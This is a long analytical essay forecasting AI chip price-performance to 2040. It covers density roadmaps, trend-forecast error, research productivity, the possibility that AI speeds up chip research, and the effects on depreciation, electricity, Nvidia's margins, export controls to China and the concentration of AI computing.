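Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, estimated a limit on the price of computation instead of its speed. According to Epoch AI's summary of her 2020 report, better transistors, specialised chips and greater economic efficiency could make computation about a million times cheaper than in 2020 before progress levels off. She assumed that the price halves every two and a half years. A millionfold reduction takes about 20 halvings, so at that pace chips would reach the limit around 2070. Even if computation per dollar grew 49% a year, they would reach it only around 2055, so the limit hardly constrains a forecast for 2040.

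Conventional chips could not reach Cotra's limit, a millionfold increase in operations per dollar. Nvidia's A100 cost very roughly $10,000 in 2020 and can perform 3 × 10²² 16-bit operations in three years, or 3 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, so the limit is 3 × 10²⁴ per dollar. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 45 million joules. Even a chip that cost nothing would have to perform 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, over 200 times the central estimate of what CMOS can achieve. Reaching the limit would therefore require either a different technology or far cheaper electricity.

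In 2021 Veedrac, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. For the higher figure, Veedrac assumed that manufacturers could stack many layers of transistors without losing much space to wiring and power. The lower figure came from the industry's roadmap, which implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, compared with some 50 million on Nvidia's GPUs of 2020. Nvidia's Rubin has 210 million per square millimetre. A similar chip made on TSMC's A14 process would have about 310 million if TSMC achieves the gains it has announced, less than a third of what the roadmap implied for 2028.

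In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac reviewed the argument and found a "stark lack of progress" in density. The densest chips had become only about 35% denser, largely because SRAM had stopped shrinking. The roadmap's target of 8 nanometres for half the distance between wires had slipped from 2028 to 2033. Specialisation had made accelerators so much faster that Veedrac could no longer tell how much density had contributed.

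Veedrac had also expected one of many new memory technologies to replace DRAM, but little more was heard of most of them. Ordinary DRAM kept doubling in density about once a decade, more than Veedrac had expected, and the plan to build it in layers looked increasingly credible. Veedrac concluded that novel nanotechnologies "just have a really, really bad base rate".

Jacob Cannell, a reader of the original article, made a more precise forecast, giving a 65% chance that GPUs would perform ten times as many operations per joule by 2028 and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. Rubin performs about five times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the A100, the leading AI chip at the time of the forecast, but only 2.2 times as many 16-bit ones. A tenfold gain by 2028 is still possible at 8 bits but very unlikely at 16.

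Veedrac was right that physics leaves a lot of room for chips to improve, but this is little help in predicting when they will. Manufacturers can be far from every fundamental limit and still need three years for a 20% gain.

### How wrong trend forecasts tend to be

Another approach is to set aside the causes of progress and test how well simple trends have predicted costs in the past. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past date, they forecast later costs using only the earlier data, then compared the forecasts with actual costs.

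Two rules did best. Moore's law in its general form says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the two gave similar results because production usually grows exponentially as well:

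cost = B × e^(−at) and production = C × e^(gt), so cost is proportional to production^(−a/g)

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of Moore's law and Wright's law usually go in the same direction and are about equally large. Their forecasts would diverge if growth in AI chip production slowed. If production grew half as fast, Wright's law would predict that costs also fall half as fast, while Moore's law would predict that costs keep falling at the same rate.

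Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts go wrong. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks never cancel out systematically, so errors accumulate. After τ years, the variance of the error is

K² / (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

K is the typical size of a yearly change around the trend, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and θ is the extent to which one year's shock carries over into the next. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors of past forecasts for 53 technologies. The term τ comes from new shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in estimating the trend. The second term dominates when there is little data.

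The table shows the formula's results for 14 years. For transistors, K comes from 38 years of cost data. For AI chips, it comes from Farmer and Lafond's finding that technologies that improve faster do so more erratically, with K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly improvement, measured in logarithms.

| Trend | Yearly changes (m) | K | Typical error after 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per transistor, falling 39% a year | 37 | 0.24 | factor of 4 either way |
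| GPU computation per dollar, doubling every 2.5 years | 15 | 0.23 | factor of 5 either way |
| AI chip computation per dollar since 2023, rising 49% a year | 3 | 0.32 | factor of almost 40 either way |

"Typical" here means one standard deviation, so about a third of forecasts would miss by more. The last row shows that three years of data are a weak basis for forecasting 2040.

Transistor costs are a hard test for the formula. If the cost of a transistor had kept falling by 39% a year, it would have dropped about 245-fold between 2013 and 2024. The prices of Apple's phone chips imply a drop of about 7.5-fold after inflation, so the extrapolation was off by a factor of over 30. By the formula, the typical error over 11 years should be a factor of 3.4, and an error as large as this one should occur only a few times in a thousand.

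Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. That holds across the 53 technologies in their data, but the transistor's trend broke even though it was one of the fastest-improving technologies and had one of the longest records. Their forecasts for more than 11 years ahead also tended to be slightly too optimistic, although they had little data for such long periods.

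### The research behind each doubling

Trends do not continue by themselves, and the effort needed to maintain Moore's law has grown enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split progress into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density grew by a steady 35% a year, while research productivity, meaning the density growth rate per researcher, fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity keeps falling at that rate, research effort would have to grow 2.6-fold over the next 14 years to maintain the same pace of density growth.

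Under TSMC's and Imec's plans, transistor density grows by only 6 to 10% a year, more slowly than in the period Bloom and colleagues studied. Unless the number of researchers has fallen sharply, each one now adds several times less to density than one did then. Part of this drop arises because density doesn't fully reflect researchers' work on packaging, memory links and power delivery.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so fast in semiconductors because companies expanded research so fast and used up the easier ideas. Chips are an extreme case of a general pattern. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

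### Whether AI could supply the research

If the number of researchers limits chip progress, AI that can do their work could speed it up. Better chips would then run more of this AI, which would design still better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calls this the chip technology feedback loop. The loop covers the intellectual work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, but not building factories.

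Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, which *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each round provides enough additional research to complete the next one faster, and slows down if r is below 1.

Their estimate of r for chips starts at about 5, measuring output in FLOP/s per dollar and counting both equipment and people as research inputs. Human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of the research, which lowers r to 3. They double this to 6 because more computing power also makes the AI researchers themselves more capable, then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. They give roughly 65% odds that this loop alone would produce accelerating progress if regulation and other human obstacles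 did not slow it.

The findings on research productivity are consistent with this, because r can be well above 1 even when research becomes much less productive. When research grows steadily, cumulative research grows at the same rate, so r is the growth rate of output divided by that of research. The figures from Bloom and colleagues give 35 / 6.8, or again about 5.

But the same calculation gives a much lower r for density today. If research effort still grows by 6.8% a year and density by 6 to 10%, r is between 0.9 and 1.5. For computation per dollar, which doubles about every two and a half years, r is still about 4. Much of that growth came from specialised matrix units and other changes that designers cannot repeat, so an r of 4 is probably too high for the 2030s.

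The forecast depends heavily on r. Suppose AI raised research effort to ten times its present level from 2030 to 2040. Because effort has grown at 6.8% a year for decades, all past research amounts to about 15 years of work at the current level. The ten years of faster research would add 100 years' worth, multiplying the total by 7.8. With an r of 1, chips would also become 7.8 times as good. With an r of 3, they would become 7.8³, or about 470, times as good, which is more than the hundredfold gain that Davidson and colleagues consider possible with the current technology.

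This calculation assumes that ten times as much thinking is as useful as ten times as much of every research input, but chip researchers also need test wafers, machines and months of processing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will soon add research effort far faster than the human workforce can, but that gains will be smaller in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. If thinking took 60% of the time needed to develop a process and AI made it instantaneous, the remaining 40% would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2.5.

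Production adds further delays. Davidson and colleagues note that factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but need about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. Fitting new technology into existing factories takes many months, and building new factories takes years. TSMC needs five to seven years for a new process, so at that pace a new transistor idea that AI produced in 2035 would reach customers between 2040 and 2042. AI could shorten these delays, but it would have to do so early to affect 2040. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* adds that companies will automate research tasks gradually, which makes a sudden jump less likely.

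So far, AI has helped most clearly with design. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its programming system AlphaEvolve had found a way to remove unnecessary bits from a matrix-multiplication circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google added the change to a future TPU. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of software for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. These savings are small compared with the gains from a new generation of chips.

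In 2026 Chen and colleagues, including researchers from Nvidia, Google, AMD and the design-software company Synopsys, called for using AI in every stage of chip design, from writing circuit descriptions to checking them, partly because AI models change within months while hardware takes years to develop. They describe this as a goal for the next ten years and say it still requires open data sets, standard tests and language models that can interpret circuits.

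Faster design would let companies adapt chips to new AI models sooner and make specialised chips affordable for smaller buyers. It would improve raw efficiency less, because the overhead of current GPUs is already down to about 11%. Manufacturing research could bring larger gains, but it depends most heavily on experiments. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, finds no consensus on whether automated AI research would accelerate or level off, and warns that new data may not settle the question. It covers AI research in general, where experiments are much shorter than in chip manufacturing.

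### Three scenarios for computation per dollar

Computation per dollar could keep growing by 49% a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, which would multiply it by about 270 over 14 years. If it doubled every two and a half years, as it has over the longer term, it would grow about 50-fold in that time. If growth slowed to 10% a year, it would grow about fourfold.

Nvidia's B200 sells for about $35,000 and costs about $6,400 to produce, including $2,900 for memory. The last column of the table shows how far the production cost of the same amount of computation would have to fall at each rate, assuming that the chips of 2026 have a similar markup and that competition forces sellers to charge only twice their costs. Both historical trends exclude savings from shorter number formats, so those savings would be additional.

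| Growth per year | Gain by 2040 | Price of computation that costs $35,000 today | Required fall in production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4-fold | $9,200 | 1.4-fold |
| 32% (doubling every 2.5 years) | 49-fold | $720 | 18-fold |
| 49% | 270-fold | $130 | 97-fold |

If the long-term trend is the best guess, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives about a one in seven chance that the gain exceeds 270-fold and a one in fifteen chance that it is less than fourfold. The formula does not account for physical limits, so the first figure is probably too high and the second too low, unless AI changes the pace of research.

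A fourfold gain would require hardly any technical progress. The price of $9,200 is well above what the chip costs to make today, so lower markups alone could produce this gain. Growth would be this slow only if, for a long time, wafer prices kept rising as fast as density, memory stayed scarce, and Nvidia's competitors failed to push prices down. The first two have happened recently, but high prices attract new factories and rival chips.

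The 49-fold gain is possible with known technology if most plans succeed. Logic would have to become about four times as dense, as Imec plans, without wafers becoming more expensive, and each transistor would have to do four to five times as much arithmetic. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit work per transistor rose 2.1-fold, but 16-bit work did not rise. Memory would have to keep up too. If the bandwidth of a memory stack keeps doubling every 3.3 years, it will rise 19-fold by 2040, which is just enough provided that stacks stop getting more expensive.

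A 270-fold gain would require the whole accelerator to sell for less than a twentieth of what its memory alone costs now. Denser logic could contribute a factor of four at most, so nearly all of the gain would have to come from much cheaper memory and from designs that do far more with each transistor. That would probably require layered DRAM or computing inside memory well before the late 2030s, and AI that speeds up manufacturing research early enough for factories to use the results. Energy efficiency would also have to improve faster than it does now. At 28% a year it would rise 32-fold by 2040, so a dollar's worth of chips would draw over eight times as much power as today.

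## What slower chip progress would do to the cost and supply of AI computing

If computation per dollar grew only fourfold by 2040 instead of 49-fold, each dollar would buy about a twelfth as much computing as on the long-term trend. The total amount of computing could fall short by less, because buyers could spend more, chips would keep their value for longer, and sellers could accept lower profits. How much these adjustments help depends mostly on whether spending on AI keeps growing.

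### Spending and price-performance

Growth in computing capacity has two parts:

growth in capacity sold = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Price-performance has recently grown by 49% a year, so spending must have grown by about 68% a year (2.5/1.49 ≈ 1.68). The table shows how fast the computing power sold would grow if either spending or price-performance stopped growing.

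| Spending | Price-performance | Growth in capacity sold | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +68% a year | +49% a year | 2.5× a year | 98× |
| +68% a year | +10% a year | 1.85× a year | 21× |
| +68% a year | level | 1.68× a year | 13× |
| level | +49% a year | 1.49× a year | 7× |
| level | level | none | 1× |

Higher spending accounts for more of the growth in AI computing than better price-performance does, and its share would be larger still if price-performance returned to its long-term trend of 32% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Their price-performance therefore improved by about 32% a year, the same as the long-term trend.

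Higher spending drove most of the growth in AI computing in 2024, while better price-performance contributed more in 2025. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips tripled from $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024, while price-performance rose by only 23%. In 2025 spending rose by 63%, to $196 billion, and price-performance by 91%. Fast-growing spending can therefore hide a pause in chip progress for a year or two.

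Capacity in use would also keep growing for a while after sales levelled off. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the total sold to date is about 1.67 times the latest year's sales. Another year of sales at that same level would add 60% to the total, and five years would quadruple it, before subtracting chips that owners retire.

Growth has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips begin. Spending showed no sign of levelling off by mid-2026. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue reached $89 billion, 117% more than a year earlier.

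That pace will be hard to finance. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings. Epoch AI puts all capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. Five more years of 68% growth would raise it to $13 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's present economic output. Spending growth will probably have to slow well before chip progress reaches a physical limit.

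### The argument for a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) makes this argument about the systems that train the largest AI models. The figures for 2028 and 2030 are extrapolated from the trend.

| Year | Chips | 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
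| 2028 | | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | | | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026 speed grew about 3.55-fold a year. Nesov considers $140 billion for one system barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once funding stops growing, the leading system can grow only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov puts at 40% a year. The six years to 2028 would increase speed about 2,000-fold. At 40% a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take

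ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22 years

so it would arrive around 2050. Nesov adds that the extra computing would also be less useful for training on text. A model that made full use of the 2028 system might need 1,400 trillion tokens of text, and the largest training sets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion.

Raising the $140 billion needed for 2028 now looks easier than it did in 2025, since that is about a seventh of one year's capital spending on AI. The size of single sites may fall behind Nesov's trend first. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, somewhat more than Nesov's system for 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, about half of what the trend implies for that date. Companies can partly make up for this by training one model across several sites.

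Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the slower growth of the ten leading supercomputers and projected that the largest one would cost $200 billion in June 2030. On that path, funding would reach its limit a few years later, but the same calculation would apply from then on.

Larger projects take longer to build, which could also slow the growth of AI computing, but construction has so far held back growth less than Epoch AI expected in 2025. It argued then that data centres of more than a gigawatt would take several years to build and that expanding a chip factory takes about two. It expected the Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI now estimates that gigawatt data centres take only 2.1 years, and much of Hyperion's capacity is now expected earlier, possibly by two years or more.

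Readers of Nesov's post questioned the 22-year figure. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink when demand stopped growing, which would make data centres cheaper. Nesov calculated that even removing all avoidable margins would cut the cost of a system by about 60%, equal to 2.8 years of progress. Another reader started from the supply of chips instead of money. If factories produced 30% more AI chip area each year and each square millimetre became 20% faster, total computing would grow by 56% a year, and a 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

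The most serious objection makes the slowdown worse. Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if spending on chips stops growing, research budgets stop growing too, and each further gain in price-performance needs more research than the last. The figures behind the forecasts of accelerating chip progress give a sense of the size of this effect. They imply that computation per dollar has risen with roughly the fourth power of cumulative research, and that all past research amounts to about 15 years of work at today's level. If research stayed at that level for 22 years, computation per dollar would rise by

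((15 + 22) / 15)⁴ ≈ 37-fold

instead of 2,000-fold.

Nesov replied that the industry has not yet seen the results of the spending boom because advances in chipmaking take many years. In the same calculation, 22 years would bring an 850-fold gain if research first tripled and then levelled off. The objection is therefore much weaker if spending settles at a high level than if it falls back after a boom. In both cases, the fourth power is probably too optimistic for the 2030s.

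### What it costs to own a chip for a year

A chip's purchase price is a poor guide to the cost of computing, because a chip that stays useful for ten years costs less per year than one that is obsolete after three. Economists therefore calculate a user cost:

user cost per year = price × (interest + wear + yearly loss of value)

Interest is what the owner pays to borrow the money, or could have earned by investing it elsewhere. Wear covers chips that fail. The loss of value comes from competition with newer chips. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing next year, a chip bought today will be worth 1/1.49, or 67%, of its price by then, even if it still works perfectly. The table assumes 10% interest, 5% wear and a chip that costs $35,000, about the price of Nvidia's B200.

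| Yearly progress | Loss of value | User cost per year | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 33% | 48% of price | $1.91 |
| 32% | 24% | 39% | $1.57 |
| 10% | 9% | 24% | $0.96 |
| None | 0% | 15% | $0.60 |

If yearly growth in computation per dollar of purchase price slowed from 49% to 10%, the yearly cost of each chip would halve. This saving would come only once, while the loss from slower progress would grow every year. After t years, computation per dollar of purchase price would be (1.49/1.10)ᵗ times lower than without the slowdown. That ratio reaches two after 2.3 years, which cancels the saving, and buyers are worse off from then on. By 2040, computation would be about 70 times lower per dollar of purchase price and about 35 times lower per dollar of yearly cost.

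Longer chip lives would also give older chips a larger share of a fleet's capacity. If a company spends the same amount on chips every year, at 49% progress its entire fleet has as much capacity as 2.8 years' purchases of the latest chips, because its older chips are much slower. At 10% progress, the figure is 7.3 years. A company with a large fleet would then keep its advantage over a newcomer for much longer.

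### How long AI chips last

Whether chips lose value this fast is publicly disputed. Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected life, so assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profit. Microsoft and Alphabet assume four to six years for some of their servers. The investor Michael Burry argues that this is too long because Nvidia releases new products every 12 to 18 months. He estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He puts the true economic life at two to three years, according to *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026).

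The user-cost formula shows how much the answer depends on chip progress. The table gives a chip's remaining value as a share of its price, assuming 5% wear a year.

| Age | Six-year accounting life | 49% progress | 10% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 83% | 64% | 86% |
| 3 years | 50% | 26% | 64% |
| 6 years | 0% | 7% | 41% |

At 49% progress, companies that use a six-year life considerably overstate the value of young chips, as Burry says, although a three-year-old chip still has some value. At 10% progress, a six-year life would be too short.

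Physical wear hardly matters. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight, though both still worked. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year overstates wear because it counts interruptions, most of which a restart fixes. It comes from Meta, which had 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At an American supercomputing centre with about a thousand A100s and H100s, operators replaced only six cards, equivalent to 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. The H100 figure is very rough because it rests on two cards. With 1% wear instead of 5%, the user cost would be 44% of the price at 49% progress and 20% at 10% progress, so the gain from slower progress would be slightly larger.

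Market prices have fallen much more slowly than the formula predicts. Epoch AI puts the price of a new H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a decline of 7% a year. Rents have also fallen more slowly than predicted. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that $2.74 with a median of $3.53 for advertised offers in the same week of October. Nesov estimates the full cost of an H100 with its server, network and building at about $49,000. At 49% progress, the formula gives a rent of $2.68 an hour for such a system when it is new and $0.81 three years later. In late 2026 an H100 thus still rented for about as much as the formula gives for a new one.

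Newer chips rent for even more relative to their price. At the end of November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. At that rate, five months' rent on a B200 in constant use would equal its purchase price, though the owner has other costs besides the chip. These are implied prices, and large customers with long contracts may pay much less.

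Scarcity probably explains this. Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that supply would stay short at least until the end of the company's 2028 financial year. While new chips are scarce, old ones don't have to compete with them. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, nine years after Nvidia released the chip. This is good evidence that chips stay useful for more than three years, but weaker evidence that they hold their value, since a chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds its running costs, even if that rent is a fraction of the original.

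A shortage can also end. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, but the rents EconoTimes collected that week were rising for the H100, H200 and B200 and falling only for the B300. Duprey notes that Rubin could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. Burry's estimate was too pessimistic for 2026, but it could still prove right for chips bought at the peak of the shortage if supply catches up and progress stays fast, so slower progress would be the best protection for their owners.

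### Electricity's share of the cost

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing today because chips are so expensive and lose value so quickly. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the 200,000 chips and other hardware in Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much power costs about $210 million a year, or 3% of the hardware's price.

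| Yearly progress | User cost of the hardware | Electricity's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | $3.4 billion a year | 6% |
| 32% | $2.7 billion | 7% |
| 10% | $1.7 billion | 11% |
| 10%, hardware at half the price | $0.8 billion | 20% |

The electricity bill is the same in every row. Its share of the total cost rises because the owner can spread the hardware's cost over more years, and it rises further if sellers cut their margins. Cheap power would then matter more when choosing a site, and designers would have more reason to save energy even if that took extra silicon.

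Owners keep old chips running because the electricity costs far less than the rent the chips earn. Colossus needs 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networks, and that electricity costs 12 cents an hour. If an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, its rent would have to fall by more than 95% before electricity alone made it unprofitable. If rents fell in line with chip progress of 49% a year, that would take about eight years, close to the ages at which cloud companies have retired their GPUs. Staff and maintenance costs would shorten that time. With progress of 10% a year, it would take over thirty years, so wear or a lack of spare parts would end the chip's life first.

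If a data centre cannot get a larger grid connection, its owner may have to replace chips earlier, because each old chip uses electricity that a more efficient one could use. Rubin performs 2.7 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the H100, so replacing H100s with Rubin chips multiplies a site's 8-bit computing by 2.7 without more power. When progress slows, companies lose this option and can add computing only by adding power.

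The effect on total demand for power follows from

growth in power = growth in computing / growth in operations per joule

Pilz and colleagues found that the efficiency of leading supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year. Computing grew 2.5-fold a year, so power should have grown 1.9-fold, which is close to the doubling they measured. If spending kept growing by 68% a year but price-performance grew by only 10% and efficiency did not improve, computing and power would both grow 1.85-fold a year. Slower chip progress would therefore hardly reduce the growth in demand for electricity, but AI companies would get less computing from that electricity than if efficiency had kept improving.

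AI already uses tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, which Epoch AI compares to the use of New York state. If past trends continue, the largest single AI system will need 9 gigawatts in 2030, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues consider power the most likely limit on further growth and expect companies to respond by spreading training over several locations. The pressure would ease only if spending levelled off, because a constant budget would add a nearly constant amount of power demand each year.

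### Nvidia's margins and custom chips

Nvidia could make up for several years of slow technical progress by lowering its prices. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies that about 80% of the chip's price is gross profit.

If Nvidia priced a B200 at twice its production cost, the chip would sell for $12,800 instead of $35,000, and computation per dollar would rise 2.7-fold. That equals two and a half years of progress at 49% a year, but more than ten years at 10%. The real room for price cuts is probably smaller. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia sells most of its chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins, and that the production cost leaves out research and software. Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* puts the whole company's gross margin at 75%. Cutting that to 50% would halve prices,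 which equals about seven years of progress at 10%. It would also reduce the profit that pays for research, so later chips could improve less.

Nvidia has no reason to cut prices until customers have alternatives, and slower progress makes alternatives easier to develop. Turning a detailed design into hardware takes about 18 months. In that time, a market leader's chips get about 80% better if they improve by 49% a year, but only 15% better if they improve by 10% a year. A finished design would also stay competitive for longer, which spreads its cost over more chips. Live in the Future estimates that Nvidia makes a gross profit of $28,500 on each B200. A company that designed its own chip and avoided paying all of that profit would recover a $500 million design cost after about 17,500 chips. It would actually need more, because its manufacturing partners also charge a margin and its first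 chips may be slower or need new software.

Google is the furthest along with custom chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's. Google and Broadcom have also begun to sell TPUs to other companies. Google made these gains while Nvidia's chips were improving quickly, so custom chips can succeed without a slowdown. A slowdown would mainly help designers with smaller budgets than Google's and those who cannot release a new chip every year.

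### China under export controls

Slower chip progress would also help manufacturers that are behind, including Samsung, Intel and the Chinese chip industry. If transistor density doubles every seven to eleven years, as TSMC and Imec plan, a factory five years behind the leader would make chips with 60 to 75% of the leader's density. At the pace of Moore's law, its chips would have less than a fifth of the leader's density.

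The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it and its allies also restrict exports of the machines used to make them. For several years Nvidia sold weaker chips designed to comply with the rules. They made up about 15% of its sales while they were legal, according to Epoch AI. One of them, the H20, offered only a third as much peak computing speed per dollar as the H100, although its fast memory helped compensate for this when running models.

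Huawei's chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the Ascend 910C cost $20,000 and had about three quarters of an H100's performance, so it offered nearly as much computing per dollar as the H100, which had appeared two years earlier. But in each of the first three quarters of 2024, Huawei sold Ascend chips with the combined power of only about 45,000 H100s, while Nvidia sold 550,000 to 790,000 H100s and H200s. Epoch AI warns that the figures for Huawei are especially uncertain.

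The gap between Chinese and American AI computing capacity was still large in late 2026. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Ascend chips. Its capacity is equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s, which is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and about the same as the leading American training systems of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of all AI computing power since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

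Slower growth at the frontier would shrink this gap even if China stayed just as many months behind. The record for the capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months, so a site with 7% of the record is about 27 months behind. If the record grew by only 10% a year, a site 27 months behind would have about 80% of it. But the delay could grow. China cannot buy EUV machines, and a shortage of memory or of working chips would limit the number of accelerators even if the best ones improved slowly.

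Slower chip progress would weaken export controls that allow the sale of older or weaker chips, because buyers would lose less by not having the newest ones. Chips that China had already imported would also stay useful for longer, so a temporary relaxation would have lasting effects. IFP, an American think tank, analysed a proposal to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market that would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and exceed the export threshold more than 18 times over. IFP concluded that Chinese laboratories could then build supercomputers as powerful as those of their American rivals at a similar cost. Nvidia was also due to sell the H200 in China in 2026. If chips improved slowly, limits on their number would become more important than limits on their speed, because a buyer could make up for small differences in speed by buying more.

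### Whether slower progress spreads or concentrates AI

Fast chip progress lets small developers catch up without spending more. Suppose a leading company spends ten times as much on a system as a rival can afford. At 49% progress a year, the rival can buy the same computing with its own budget after six years. At 10%, it has to wait 24 years. Outspending rivals would then give a company a much longer lead, and the only quick way to train a larger model would be to pay for more chips. Constantin made this point in 2023 when discussing an end to Moore's law. Even then, only a few organisations could afford the largest models.

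Cheap credit would also become a bigger advantage. At 49% progress, the user cost of a chip is 43% of its price for a company that borrows at 5% and 53% for one that borrows at 15%. At 10% progress, the figures are 19% and 29%. The company borrowing at 15% goes from paying about a quarter more than the other to paying about half more, because interest makes up more of the cost when chips lose value slowly.

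Ownership of AI computing was already becoming more concentrated while chips improved quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the supercomputing power in their data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, mostly at the expense of governments and universities. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing probably does not yet go to the most advanced models, but that the top laboratories may get a much larger share within a few years. They could therefore keep growing for some time after total production slowed, by outbidding other buyers.

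Slower chip progress could instead widen access to AI, because software keeps improving when hardware does not. If the largest systems stop growing quickly, better methods can give smaller ones the same abilities before the leaders have moved far ahead. Constantin's example was Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that developers could adapt from an existing model in three hours for less than $100. On some tasks, it came close to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. But Alpaca learned partly from examples that a larger model had written, and Constantin notes that such models lack the flexibility of large ones. Lower margins, more suppliers and a large stock of old but useful chips would also make hardware easier to obtain.

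Which of these effects is stronger depends on spending. If chip progress slows while the richest companies keep increasing their budgets, they will hold a growing share of AI computing, because others will not be able to catch up by waiting for prices to fall. If those budgets level off too, the leading systems will grow slowly and rivals two or three years behind will have nearly as much computing, unless companies with large fleets of chips buy up most of the new supply.
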